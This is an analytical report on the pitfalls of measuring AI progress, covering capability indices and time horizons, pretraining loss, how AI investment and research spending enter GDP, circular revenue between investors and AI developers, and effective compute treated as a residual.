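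He suggests that the exponential growth arises partly because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Each equal gain in a model's ability would then multiply the length of task it can do by the same factor, so the logarithm of the time horizon would be a more natural scale. Epoch AI uses the logarithm when it looks for accelerations, because this makes past progress roughly linear.

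The choice of axis can change the apparent shape of progress for the same models. Epoch AI found that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) estimates a model's time horizon in minutes from its capability score C. The table applies this formula to four OpenAI models at their high-effort settings. The time horizons and monthly gains are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Release | Capability | Gain per month | Estimated time horizon | Gain per month |
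|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | – | 30 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.04 | 46 minutes | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.06 | 108 minutes | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.04 | 181 minutes | 20 minutes |

The capability scores lie within 0.03 units of a straight line that rises by 0.56 units a year. The time horizons rise four times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Both columns describe the same models. The example isn't evidence that the two measures agree, because the time horizons are calculated from the capability scores.

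The same choice can reverse a conclusion about returns to compute. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year while training compute grows 5× a year, each additional unit comes with about 19 times as much compute, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. Measured by time horizon, the same progress is growth of 7.6× a year. That gives an elasticity of 1.26 with respect to compute, which looks like increasing returns (own calculation). Neither figure separates the effect of compute from that of better methods, but separating them wouldn't settle which axis to use.

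### What survives a change of axis

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI assumed. A different curve would give different steps, and the data don't show which curve is right. He points to Epoch AI's own comparison, in which the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explained 86.8 per cent. He concedes that switching curves would leave the broad results much the same.

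The best defence of the ECI is that it predicts other measures better than most single benchmarks do, which makes it useful even if its steps aren't truly equal. Epoch AI fitted its time-horizon formula on about 60 per cent of the models and used the rest to check it. The ECI score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

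A sudden change of pace also remains visible when an index is converted to another smooth scale that keeps the models in the same order. Suppose an index rises by 7 points a year until some date and by 14 points a year afterwards. The conversion multiplies the rates just before and just after that date by the same factor, so the pace still doubles at that date (own calculation). Gradual curvature can appear or disappear when the scale changes, so claims that progress is "exponential" or "diminishing" need more caution than claims that it has been "faster since September".

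However, a sudden change can come from the tests instead of the models. The ECI formula contains no dates, but benchmark designers try to tell current models apart, so the supply of benchmarks changes over time. Many benchmarks released since the start of 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and that same year developers began releasing models trained to reason. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. He thinks the ECI's faster rise since 2024 may partly reflect the shift in benchmarks towards what the new models do well.

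METR's tasks may have a similar problem. The shortest come mainly from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and progress seems to speed up around the point where models move from the first to the second. If the tasks do have this problem, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence that AI progress accelerated in 2024.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the ECI's slope parameter may already correct for the steeper benchmarks. He didn't try refitting the index on older or newer benchmarks alone. The data are so sparse that noise might hide the acceleration even if it was real.

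When comparing outputs with inputs, an analyst can safely say which of two models is more capable and can report gains in the units of a named index. A claim about the shape of the relationship between inputs and outputs needs to hold on at least one other reasonable scale. For example, a claim based on the time horizon should also hold when the analyst uses its logarithm.

### When loss and capability disagree

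In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. He uses the term perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal, including a sharp fall in loss since early 2026.

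Kaplan responded the next month with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of loss with capability. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table takes these figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the same AECI scores for GPT-4o and o3. The last column adds Epoch AI's capability estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

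| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 | 2.22 |

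GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but its AECI is 12 points below o3's. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would correspond to an AECI gain of less than one point, but AECI rose by 22 points (own calculation).

Anthropic chose these examples to argue against relying on loss alone, so they don't show how often the measures disagree. But the capability scores don't seem peculiar to Anthropic's index, since Epoch AI's estimates put all seven models in the same order. This agreement is only a check on the scores and can't show that either index measures capability correctly, because the two are closely related.

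The main reason for the mismatch is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. It teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, and it happens after developers measure pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

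Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a measure of loss can miss. His data cover reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same base-model loss, the ECI rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

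*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines thousands of publicly released models and also finds that two teams with the same budget could end up with models with very different capabilities after further training. For most tasks, though, the best performance developers could reliably reach with a given budget stayed stable over time, with the notable exception of mathematical reasoning.

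An analyst should therefore choose an output that covers the same stages of training as the input. Loss suits a study of pretraining compute, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't suit a study of total training compute. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and then another 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Total compute doubles, but the pretraining loss stays the same. Someone comparing the two would conclude that the reinforcement learning achieved nothing.

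### Comparing loss between developers

Developers usually report loss per token, but they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's loss per token lower.

For example, suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. The first model divides the words into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800, so their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67 (own calculation). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The second model would appear to have passed that point, although it predicts the words no better than the first.

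Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim that an adjustment would not be hard. But the two companies also measure loss on different text. OpenAI uses a fixed set of material from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Anthropic uses its own code. If one company's code is more repetitive, its models will have a lower loss on it, and converting units can't correct for that.

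According to Faisal, Kaplan therefore says that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights. Even steepness needs to be compared carefully, because if both models in the example reduced their total loss by 10 per cent, the first developer's curve would fall by 0.092 and the second's by 0.067 (own calculation). The percentage changes would match, but only because the text was the same.

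Comparisons within one company can have the same problem. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the change. To compare developers properly, an outside group would need to test every base model on the same text, keep that text out of all the training data and report the loss per character.

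## When spending on AI is counted as its own result

An analyst can score a model's capability without knowing what it cost. Economic outputs are harder to separate from inputs, because both are measured in dollars and the same dollars are often counted as both. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a given period, is the clearest case, since statisticians include AI investment when they calculate it.

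### How servers enter GDP

On the spending side, GDP follows from an identity:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American figures. A chapter of its handbook, *Private Fixed Investment* (2011), defines private fixed investment as spending on fixed assets, which include data centres and the servers inside them.

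Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of servers, and $70 of that pays for parts and assembly abroad. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. Subtracting the $70 removes the foreign production included in the $100, and doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy. The rise in GDP comes before the servers have produced any AI service, and it would be the same $30 if the servers were never used.

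The $30 is real income for the people who designed the chips and installed the racks, but it doesn't include any value from using the servers. If everything else stayed constant, a regression of GDP on AI investment would have a slope of 0.3, the domestic share of the hardware. Moving half of the foreign work to Texas would raise the slope to 0.65 (own calculation) without making AI any more useful.

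GDP growth depends on the change in spending. If a company buys $100 of servers every year, its purchases add nothing to growth after the first year, although it has more servers each year. If it then cuts its purchases to $50, the cut reduces growth, even though its stock of servers is still rising and it can sell more AI services.

### Why estimates of AI's contribution differ

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to choose which categories to include. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), adds up software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. Each category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP in the previous quarter times its real annualised growth. A category that is 1 per cent of GDP and grows at a 50 per cent annual rate therefore contributes about half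 a percentage point.

They then adjust for trade in computers, peripherals and parts. Because some imported computers go to consumers, they scale imports down by the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods, and treat exports the same way. This probably subtracts too little for imports at the moment. If consumers buy about as many foreign laptops as before, nearly all the growth in computer imports comes from servers.

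Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the economy's annual growth rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after a deduction of 0.45 points for net imports. In the previous quarter, it contributed 0.14 points, after a deduction of 0.61 points from 0.75.

A fivefold rise in one quarter is weak evidence about AI. Some of the rise could be due to timing. If a company imports servers in December and installs them in January, the imports count against the fourth quarter and the investment counts towards the first. In the full accounts, a rise in inventories offsets the imports, but the Federal Reserve estimate doesn't include inventories.

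TMGM's *US GDP*, a broker's post, reports that TD Securities estimated AI reduced growth by about 0.6 points in the same fourth quarter. TD's figure for investment, 0.7 points, is almost the same as the Federal Reserve economists' figure. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from imports, for which TD deducted 1.3 points because it included semiconductors as well as computers.

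*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), from the Bank of Italy, examines the first three quarters of 2025. It subtracts technology imports from all investment in information processing equipment and software, which cuts the first-quarter contribution from more than 1 point to almost 0.3.

Goldman Sachs has published much lower figures. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the bank's method, which starts from companies' revenue instead of the investment categories and subtracts price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. The bank's economists concluded that AI had added $160 billion to what they call "true GDP" since 2022, but only $45 billion to official GDP, or about 0.1 points of growth a year. They say the official figure is lower because the BEA treats chips as intermediate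 goods, which count only when someone buys a final product. Even the $160 billion comes from sales of AI infrastructure, so it measures the building of AI rather than its use.

Goldman Sachs has kept to this view. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* (2026) reports that the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at "basically zero". Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) gives about 0.1 points in September 2026 but no method, so the gap between this and the 0.73 can't be fully explained.

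| Estimate | Period | Before imports | Net of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | more than 1 | almost 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | – | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q3 2025 | – | 0.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| TD Securities | Q4 2025 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | 1.18 (own calculation) | 0.73 |
| Goldman Sachs | Yearly average, 2022 to September 2025 | – | 0.1 |

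These figures are all in percentage points of annual GDP growth. Many headlines instead report AI's share of growth, which adds another source of disagreement. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, calculated that share in three ways for the year to the second quarter of 2026. It was 50 per cent when he counted software, data centres and all information processing equipment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. It was 44 per cent with a narrower definition of equipment, and 36 per cent when he also subtracted net imports.

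A share of GDP growth also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, so a contribution of 0.3 percentage points works out to a meaningless share of minus 50 per cent (own calculation). The widely repeated claim that technology investment made up 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025 partly reflects how little everything else grew, and it also leaves out imports.

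These estimates don't show what GDP would have been without the AI boom, because the money, workers and electricity might have gone elsewhere. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and thinks technology spending displaced some of it. In the server example, if the $100 purchase displaces a $40 warehouse built entirely with domestic labour and materials, GDP is $10 lower than it would have been (own calculation), even though the servers' accounting contribution is still $30.

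These figures also don't measure AI's effect on productivity. They would be the same if the servers had never done useful work, and Soto and colleagues say that investment accounting can't capture productivity effects. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevão (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution because it includes the huge outlays, and understates its wider effect because it misses gains elsewhere. Investment in AI can therefore contribute a lot to GDP whatever AI's effect on productivity, even if it has none.

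### Research valued at what it cost

Removing servers from GDP would still leave some AI spending in it, because national accounts also treat research as investment. BEA statisticians prefer to value research at market prices, but companies don't sell most of the research they do for themselves. In those cases, the statisticians add up what the research cost to produce (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014, *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System*). In-house research made up $115.6 billion of the $210.8 billion that private businesses invested in R&D in 2007.

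Suppose two developers each spend $200 million on an in-house research project. One finds a training method that halves the cost of every later model, and the other finds nothing. The accounts record $200 million of research output for both. The ratio of research output to spending is 1 in each case, so it can't show whether research is becoming more productive. Any difference appears later, in the sales and profits of the developer that succeeded.

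Adjusting for inflation doesn't necessarily help. If statisticians deflate research output with an index of researchers' wages and equipment prices, real output grows exactly as fast as real inputs. A price index for research results would avoid this but would require measuring what the results are worth.

When OpenAI rents a cloud company's servers to train a model and records the cost as R&D, Carpinelli and colleagues classify the purchase as investment, which counts towards GDP. This matters for their argument that data centres will soon add as much to GDP through sales as they did through construction. They estimate that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run, so it pays for itself within a year if customers use it fully. But when the customer is a developer training its next model,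 the rent is also AI investment, so it isn't evidence that the investment in the rack produced something people wanted.

GDP includes both the server and the research done on it because GDP is a gross measure, which does not subtract depreciation, the value assets lose as they wear out or become obsolete. Suppose an American manufacturer sells a cloud company $100 of servers that last four years. The cloud company rents them to a developer for $40 a year, and the developer trains models that nobody pays to use and that are obsolete by the end of the fourth year. Over those four years, GDP includes $260, made up of $100 of equipment and $160 of research. The servers and research add nothing to net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, because the servers and models have lost all their value by the end (own calculation). Carpinelli and colleagues likewise expect AI data centres to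 add much less to net income than to gross income over a long period.

More kinds of assets are being valued at cost. The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard recommends treating data that companies collect for their own use as an asset, and statisticians also value this data from costs. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA article, finds that this change would raise average US growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* applies the change to growth accounting, counting data as both investment in output and a capital service in inputs. This raises the measured contribution of information technology to growth by about a third. The economy itself is unchanged, so an analyst who joins an old series to a new one would mistake a revision of definitions for an effect of technology.

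### When an accounting identity looks like a law of production

A production function is a formula for how much output a firm or economy gets from its inputs. In the most common version, the Cobb–Douglas function, each input has a constant elasticity:

Q = A × K^s × L^(1−s)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, s is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and A stands for technology. Shaikh's *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version of his 1974 critique, shows how such a function can fit perfectly without revealing anything about production. If an analyst fitted it to AI companies' accounts, with compute as the capital, a good fit would not by itself show that s measures the effect of compute.

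His starting point is that the value of output equals what workers and owners of capital receive. If w is the wage and r is the return on each unit of capital, then:

Q = wL + rK

Dividing by L gives q = w + rk, where q is output per worker and k is capital per worker. Let s now be capital's share of the payments, rk ÷ q. Because the growth of a sum is the average growth of its parts, weighted by their shares:

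growth of q = (1 − s) × growth of w + s × growth of r + s × growth of k

This holds for any accounts at all. If capital's share s stays constant, adding up the growth over time gives q = B × k^s, where B rises and falls with wages and returns. Multiplying both sides by L then gives:

Q = B × K^s × L^(1−s)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function, with B in the place of technology, yet the derivation assumed nothing about how anyone produces anything.

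For example, suppose an AI company's revenue exactly covers its wages and compute. In the first year it rents 10 units of compute at $6 million each and employs 20 researchers at $2 million each, so its revenue is $100 million. In the second year the price of compute halves to $3 million, and the company rents 40 units and employs 40 researchers at the same wage. Its revenue is now $200 million, and compute accounts for 60 per cent of it in both years. An analyst who takes 0.6 as the elasticity for compute would expect revenue to grow by a factor of 4^0.6 × 2^0.4, or 3.03. Revenue only doubled, which makes it 0.66 times what the analyst expected, so the analyst concludes that the company's technology got 34 per cent worse (own calculation). But 0.66 is 0.5^0.6, the ratio of the new compute price to the old one raised to the power of 0.6, so the calculation contains no information about the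 company's technology.

Shaikh was criticising a 1957 method by the economist Robert Solow, who used payment shares as elasticities and treated the remaining growth as technical change. Harcourt (2015), in *Humbug and the Cambridge*, recounts the dispute, and an essay by Wray printed alongside it quotes Solow's reply. Solow said his method was "in no sense a test of aggregate production functions", but a way to interpret data if one already assumes that a production function exists and that under competition each input is paid what its last unit adds to output. Harcourt and Wray both side with Shaikh, and Wray finds the reply evasive, but it is a fair defence of a limited use. An economist with independent reasons to accept those assumptions can use payment shares to divide up growth, as long as nobody presents the good fit as evidence for the assumptions.

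Shaikh had invented data for an absurd economy and shown that they fitted the function. Solow responded by running an ordinary regression on the same data, assuming that technology changed at a steady rate. The fit was poor and the coefficient on capital was negative, so a standard regression can fail. Shaikh answered that the assumption of a steady rate itself needed justifying. The algebra guarantees a good fit only if the analyst lets B follow whatever path wages and returns took, or if that path happens to be smooth.

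AI companies may not meet that condition, because the price of compute falls while compute per researcher rises. A regression that assumes steady technical change could then give almost any elasticity. Whether or not companies meet the condition, money values are a poor basis for estimating the effect of compute. Training otherwise identical models with different amounts of compute and comparing their results gives an elasticity that doesn't depend on what anyone paid.

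### Revenue that starts as investment

Revenue from customers is better evidence than cost, because someone outside the company decided the product was worth buying. That evidence is weaker when the seller gave the customer the money. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 for a claim on roughly 49 per cent of its future profits. The deal tied OpenAI closely to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

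When Microsoft invests in OpenAI, it buys a financial claim, which adds nothing to GDP. When OpenAI spends part of that money on Azure, Microsoft records cloud revenue, and any part that pays for training can enter GDP as research investment. If Microsoft then buys servers to meet OpenAI's demand, GDP includes those too. Microsoft supplies all the money in these steps. Outside money arrives only when people and businesses pay either company to use the models.

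Suppose OpenAI spent $13 billion on Azure, with $8 billion coming from Microsoft's $13 billion investment and $5 billion from OpenAI's own customers. Comparing Azure's revenue from OpenAI with Microsoft's investment would show a dollar of revenue for every dollar invested, but outside customers paid only $5 billion of that revenue. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud, so an analyst should also separate investors' money from customers' money in Amazon's cloud revenue.

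Such deals can be sound. OpenAI received computing it needed, and Microsoft received a share in a company whose models might earn far more than they cost. But it is a mistake to treat the supplier's revenue as evidence that demand for AI justified the investment. That evidence has to come from customers whose money didn't originate with the supplier.

Adding up AI companies' revenue can also count the same spending more than once when they buy from each other, even if none of them funds another. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI research tool. The toolmaker pays a developer $60 for the use of its model, and the developer pays a cloud company $40 for computing. Together the three report $200 of revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. Value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies, is $40 for the toolmaker, $20 for the developer and $40 for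 the cloud company, for a total of $100.

This double counting also inflates measured growth when the chain of companies gets longer. If the law firm had bought directly from the developer for $100 the year before, total revenue would have been $140. Adding the toolmaker makes the industry appear to grow 43 per cent (own calculation), although its only customer, the law firm, spent the same amount. The combined revenue that You and Bye report for OpenAI and Anthropic contains little double counting if the two companies sell little to each other. But adding the cloud companies' revenue would count much of the developers' spending on computing twice.

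Company valuations are even harder to separate from investment. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a chip supplier's future profits depend on how much its customers invest. Suppose cloud companies announce they will buy an extra $10 billion of chips a year for five years, and the supplier keeps half of that as profit. If investors believe the announcement, the supplier's market value could rise by up to $25 billion, ignoring discounting (own calculation). A chart of AI investment against AI valuations would show a strong link before the supplier had delivered any of the extra chips. The valuation could even rise before the investment it reflects, which would make the investment look like a result of the higher valuation.

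These valuations also affect GDP. Knightley estimates that households have gained $33 trillion in financial wealth since ChatGPT's release and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. He puts the extra consumption at $144 billion a year, or about 0.44 per cent of GDP. He attributes the whole gain to AI, which is surely too much. But some people spend more because AI shares have risen, and this raises GDP even if no one uses an AI service.

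### Taking the spending out of the output

Value added removes double counting between companies, and it can capture the production of AI services as well as investment. Using this measure, Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together contributed 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. But these industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI, and value added still includes chips built for AI companies and research valued at cost.

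A cleaner measure of output is sales to users outside the AI sector, minus any money that AI companies gave those users. These users have to include businesses, because an analyst who looked only at final demand would miss AI used in production. When a car manufacturer uses AI on its production line, the national accounts treat the AI as an intermediate input, so GDP includes only the cars. Household subscriptions are still small. Knightley cites bank data in which only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI tools.

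The name of one official series, "final sales to private domestic purchasers", is misleading for this purpose. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) tracks this series, which is consumption plus private fixed investment and so counts cloud companies' server purchases. Because the series doesn't subtract imports, the $100 server purchase adds $100 to it but only $30 to GDP. The series is useful for judging demand, but it makes the circularity worse.

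Productivity in industries that use AI is another possible output. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI. They find that labour productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but that the trend in each group has stayed fairly steady. They suggest that a widening gap could be an early sign of an effect. However, their high-exposure group contains the information industry and professional services, including data processing and computer systems design, so the gap could also widen because those companies sold more computing to AI developers. Leaving out companies that supply AI would better test what AI does for its users.

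Physical quantities, such as documents translated or customer requests resolved, measure output without using money. But they are hard to add up across different kinds of work, and a resolved request may be worth more or less than it was last year. Economists usually account for such changes by dividing sales by a quality-adjusted price index, which tracks the price of a fixed level of performance.

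### Does "AI GDP" escape the problem?

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose separate accounts for AI. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity, labour and chips from the human economy and sells AI services to it. The island's GDP is the value of its AI services and model training minus what it imports. Chips count as both an import and an investment, so buying them adds nothing to the island's GDP, which removes the circularity in the server example.

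To measure the island's production, the two economists start from data centres' power use, which they convert into hours of chip time and multiply by rental prices. This gives $219.2 billion of compute spending in the US in 2025. They assume that half of the compute goes to training and research and half to inference, that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the spending on inference compute, and that labour for those services costs 10 per cent of it. Substituting these assumptions gives:

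AI GDP = 1.2 × compute spending − electricity − data-centre labour

For 2025 the formula gives 1.2 × 219.2 − 11.9 − 0.4, or about $250.7 billion (own calculation), which matches their figure. Compute spending grew 142 per cent that year and AI GDP grew 145 per cent. An analyst who treated compute spending as an input and AI GDP as an output would find an elasticity very close to 1, almost entirely because of the formula, so AI GDP in dollars is still a circular measure of output.

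For training, the quality adjustment adds no independent information about how growth changes from year to year. Korinek and McKelvey multiply the growth of physical compute by an estimate of how much better algorithms have become. Training output grew 8.9× in 2025, of which 3.1× was compute and 2.8× was better algorithms (own calculation from their results). They use the same algorithm factor in both years they cover, so any difference in measured growth between those years comes from compute. Doubling compute would double measured output even if every extra training run failed.

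For inference, Korinek and McKelvey divide spending by a price index that tracks the cheapest available model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell by a factor of 35 a year, but models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, so the price of a given result fell by a factor of about 16. This index does contain independent information, because it comes from market prices and benchmark scores. Applying it to spending rather than to the amount of compute also avoids counting better chips twice.

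But they are still dividing compute spending by the index. If data centres ran twice as many chips on jobs that no customer wanted, measured inference output would double. It would also double if developers halved their prices in a price war while serving the same number of tokens. Korinek and McKelvey rule out the second case by assuming that profit margins stayed about the same, but acknowledge that they know little about margins. An analyst who compares real AI GDP with compute spending will therefore mostly recover the assumptions and price trends used to calculate the GDP figure.

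The size of the result is another reason for caution. Real AI GDP grew roughly 27-fold a year and reached $31 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if all of them had passed into final output, and they present this as an upper bound. A cheap model that matches an older one on benchmarks may not match it on real tasks, and a better model may add little value to much of what people ask of AI.

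The accounts are still useful for questions that don't compare AI output with compute, such as how large the sector is or how much a tax on computing might raise. They also include free use of AI, which revenue figures leave out, although they value it at cost.

If the quality-adjusted measure used sales to outside users instead of compute spending, no part of it would come from chips or power use, so an analyst could compare it with the growth of compute. For example, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold from the start of 2026 to August. If the price of a given result kept falling 16-fold a year, it fell about 5-fold in those seven months, and real sales rose about 18-fold (own calculation). The price fall is the weakest part of this calculation, because it is based on the cheapest models on one marketplace, and most of the two companies' customers pay for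 something else.

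## Effective compute and the part of progress that compute does not explain

Korinek and McKelvey's measure of training output multiplies the growth of physical compute by a factor for better algorithms. Forecasters use the same multiplication to express hardware and methods in a single unit, effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Suppose developers needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some capability, and a new method needs only 10^24. The new method is ten times as efficient, so a run that uses it with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, in units of the old method. This figure assumes that the old method would have reached the same result if scaled up tenfold, though such a run may never have been done.

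### Efficiency is what remains after compute

Analysts don't observe efficiency directly. They measure capability and compute, estimate how much capability an extra order of magnitude of compute adds, and attribute the rest of the gain to efficiency. Solow's 1957 method for breaking down economic growth has the same structure, and economists call the unexplained part of growth the Solow residual.

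For example, suppose capability rises by 12 points in a year, compute grows by 0.7 OOMs, and each OOM of compute is worth 10 points. Compute accounts for 7 points. The other 5 points are what another 0.5 OOMs of compute would add, so the analyst reports that efficiency grew 3.2× (own calculation).

Those 5 points include the effect of everything the analyst left out. If 2 of them came from practising on questions like the ones in the benchmark, efficiency in any useful sense only doubled. If the developer bought better training data, the residual includes the gains from that spending. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. The residual also includes gains from post-training, but analysts usually leave out the compute that produced them because developers publish little about it.

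Errors in the compute figures cause errors of the opposite sign in the residual. If outsiders estimate that a model used four times as much compute as it did, its developer looks a quarter as efficient as it is.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. By the usual count, that is an efficiency gain of about 33×. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT, and the two together took 103 per cent of BERT's compute (own calculation). Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that effective compute partly fails as a measure in this case, because distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without letting a developer reach a higher one with the same compute.

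### What the definition guarantees

The residual can be written as a formula. Let k be the capability gained per OOM of compute, and measure the growth of compute and efficiency in OOMs:

growth of efficiency = (growth of capability ÷ k) − growth of compute

Effective compute is compute times efficiency, so its growth in OOMs is the sum of the two. Adding the growth of compute to both sides leaves:

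growth of effective compute = growth of capability ÷ k

Physical compute has dropped out of the estimate. Two developers who each gain 12 points have both added 1.2 OOMs of effective compute, even if one bought many chips and the other bought none. A chart of capability against effective compute estimated this way is a straight line with slope k, and it would be even if the physical compute figures were random numbers. "Capability rises with effective compute" is therefore true by definition, and the chart is not evidence for scaling because it plots capability against a rescaled version of itself.

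Several related claims could be false. Capability might not rise linearly with the logarithm of physical compute when the training recipe is held fixed. The slope k might differ between recipes, and then no single efficiency figure would describe the gain from one to the other. A method that looks ten times as efficient on one benchmark might look only twice as efficient on another. An analyst can test these claims by fitting k and the efficiency trend to old models, then predicting a new model's score from its compute and release date before anyone evaluates it.

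### From AlexNet to the Llama families

Early work avoided k by holding capability fixed. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI estimated the least compute that later classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7× a year (own calculation). This cleanly measures the fall in compute needed to reach an old result. It doesn't show what AlexNet's methods would have achieved with 44 times the compute, which is also needed to calculate effective compute.

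Language models had no such fixed target. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to the parameters, training data and release dates of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about 3× a year. Epoch AI now gives that estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5× to 64×. It also reports an objection from Parker Whitfill to models in which efficiency depends only on the date. Such models assume that every developer has equally good methods at any moment, which is false, and the actual growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

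*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) replaced the single benchmark or loss with the capability scores behind the ECI. The regression that Epoch AI used there is short:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The logarithm is natural, so k here is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7).

The first step is to estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. The second step is to calculate b for every other model by subtracting k × ln F from its capability. Among frontier models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this rate by k and exponentiating converts it into a yearly compute factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or 5.9, which people quote as "about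 six times less compute each year".

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k.

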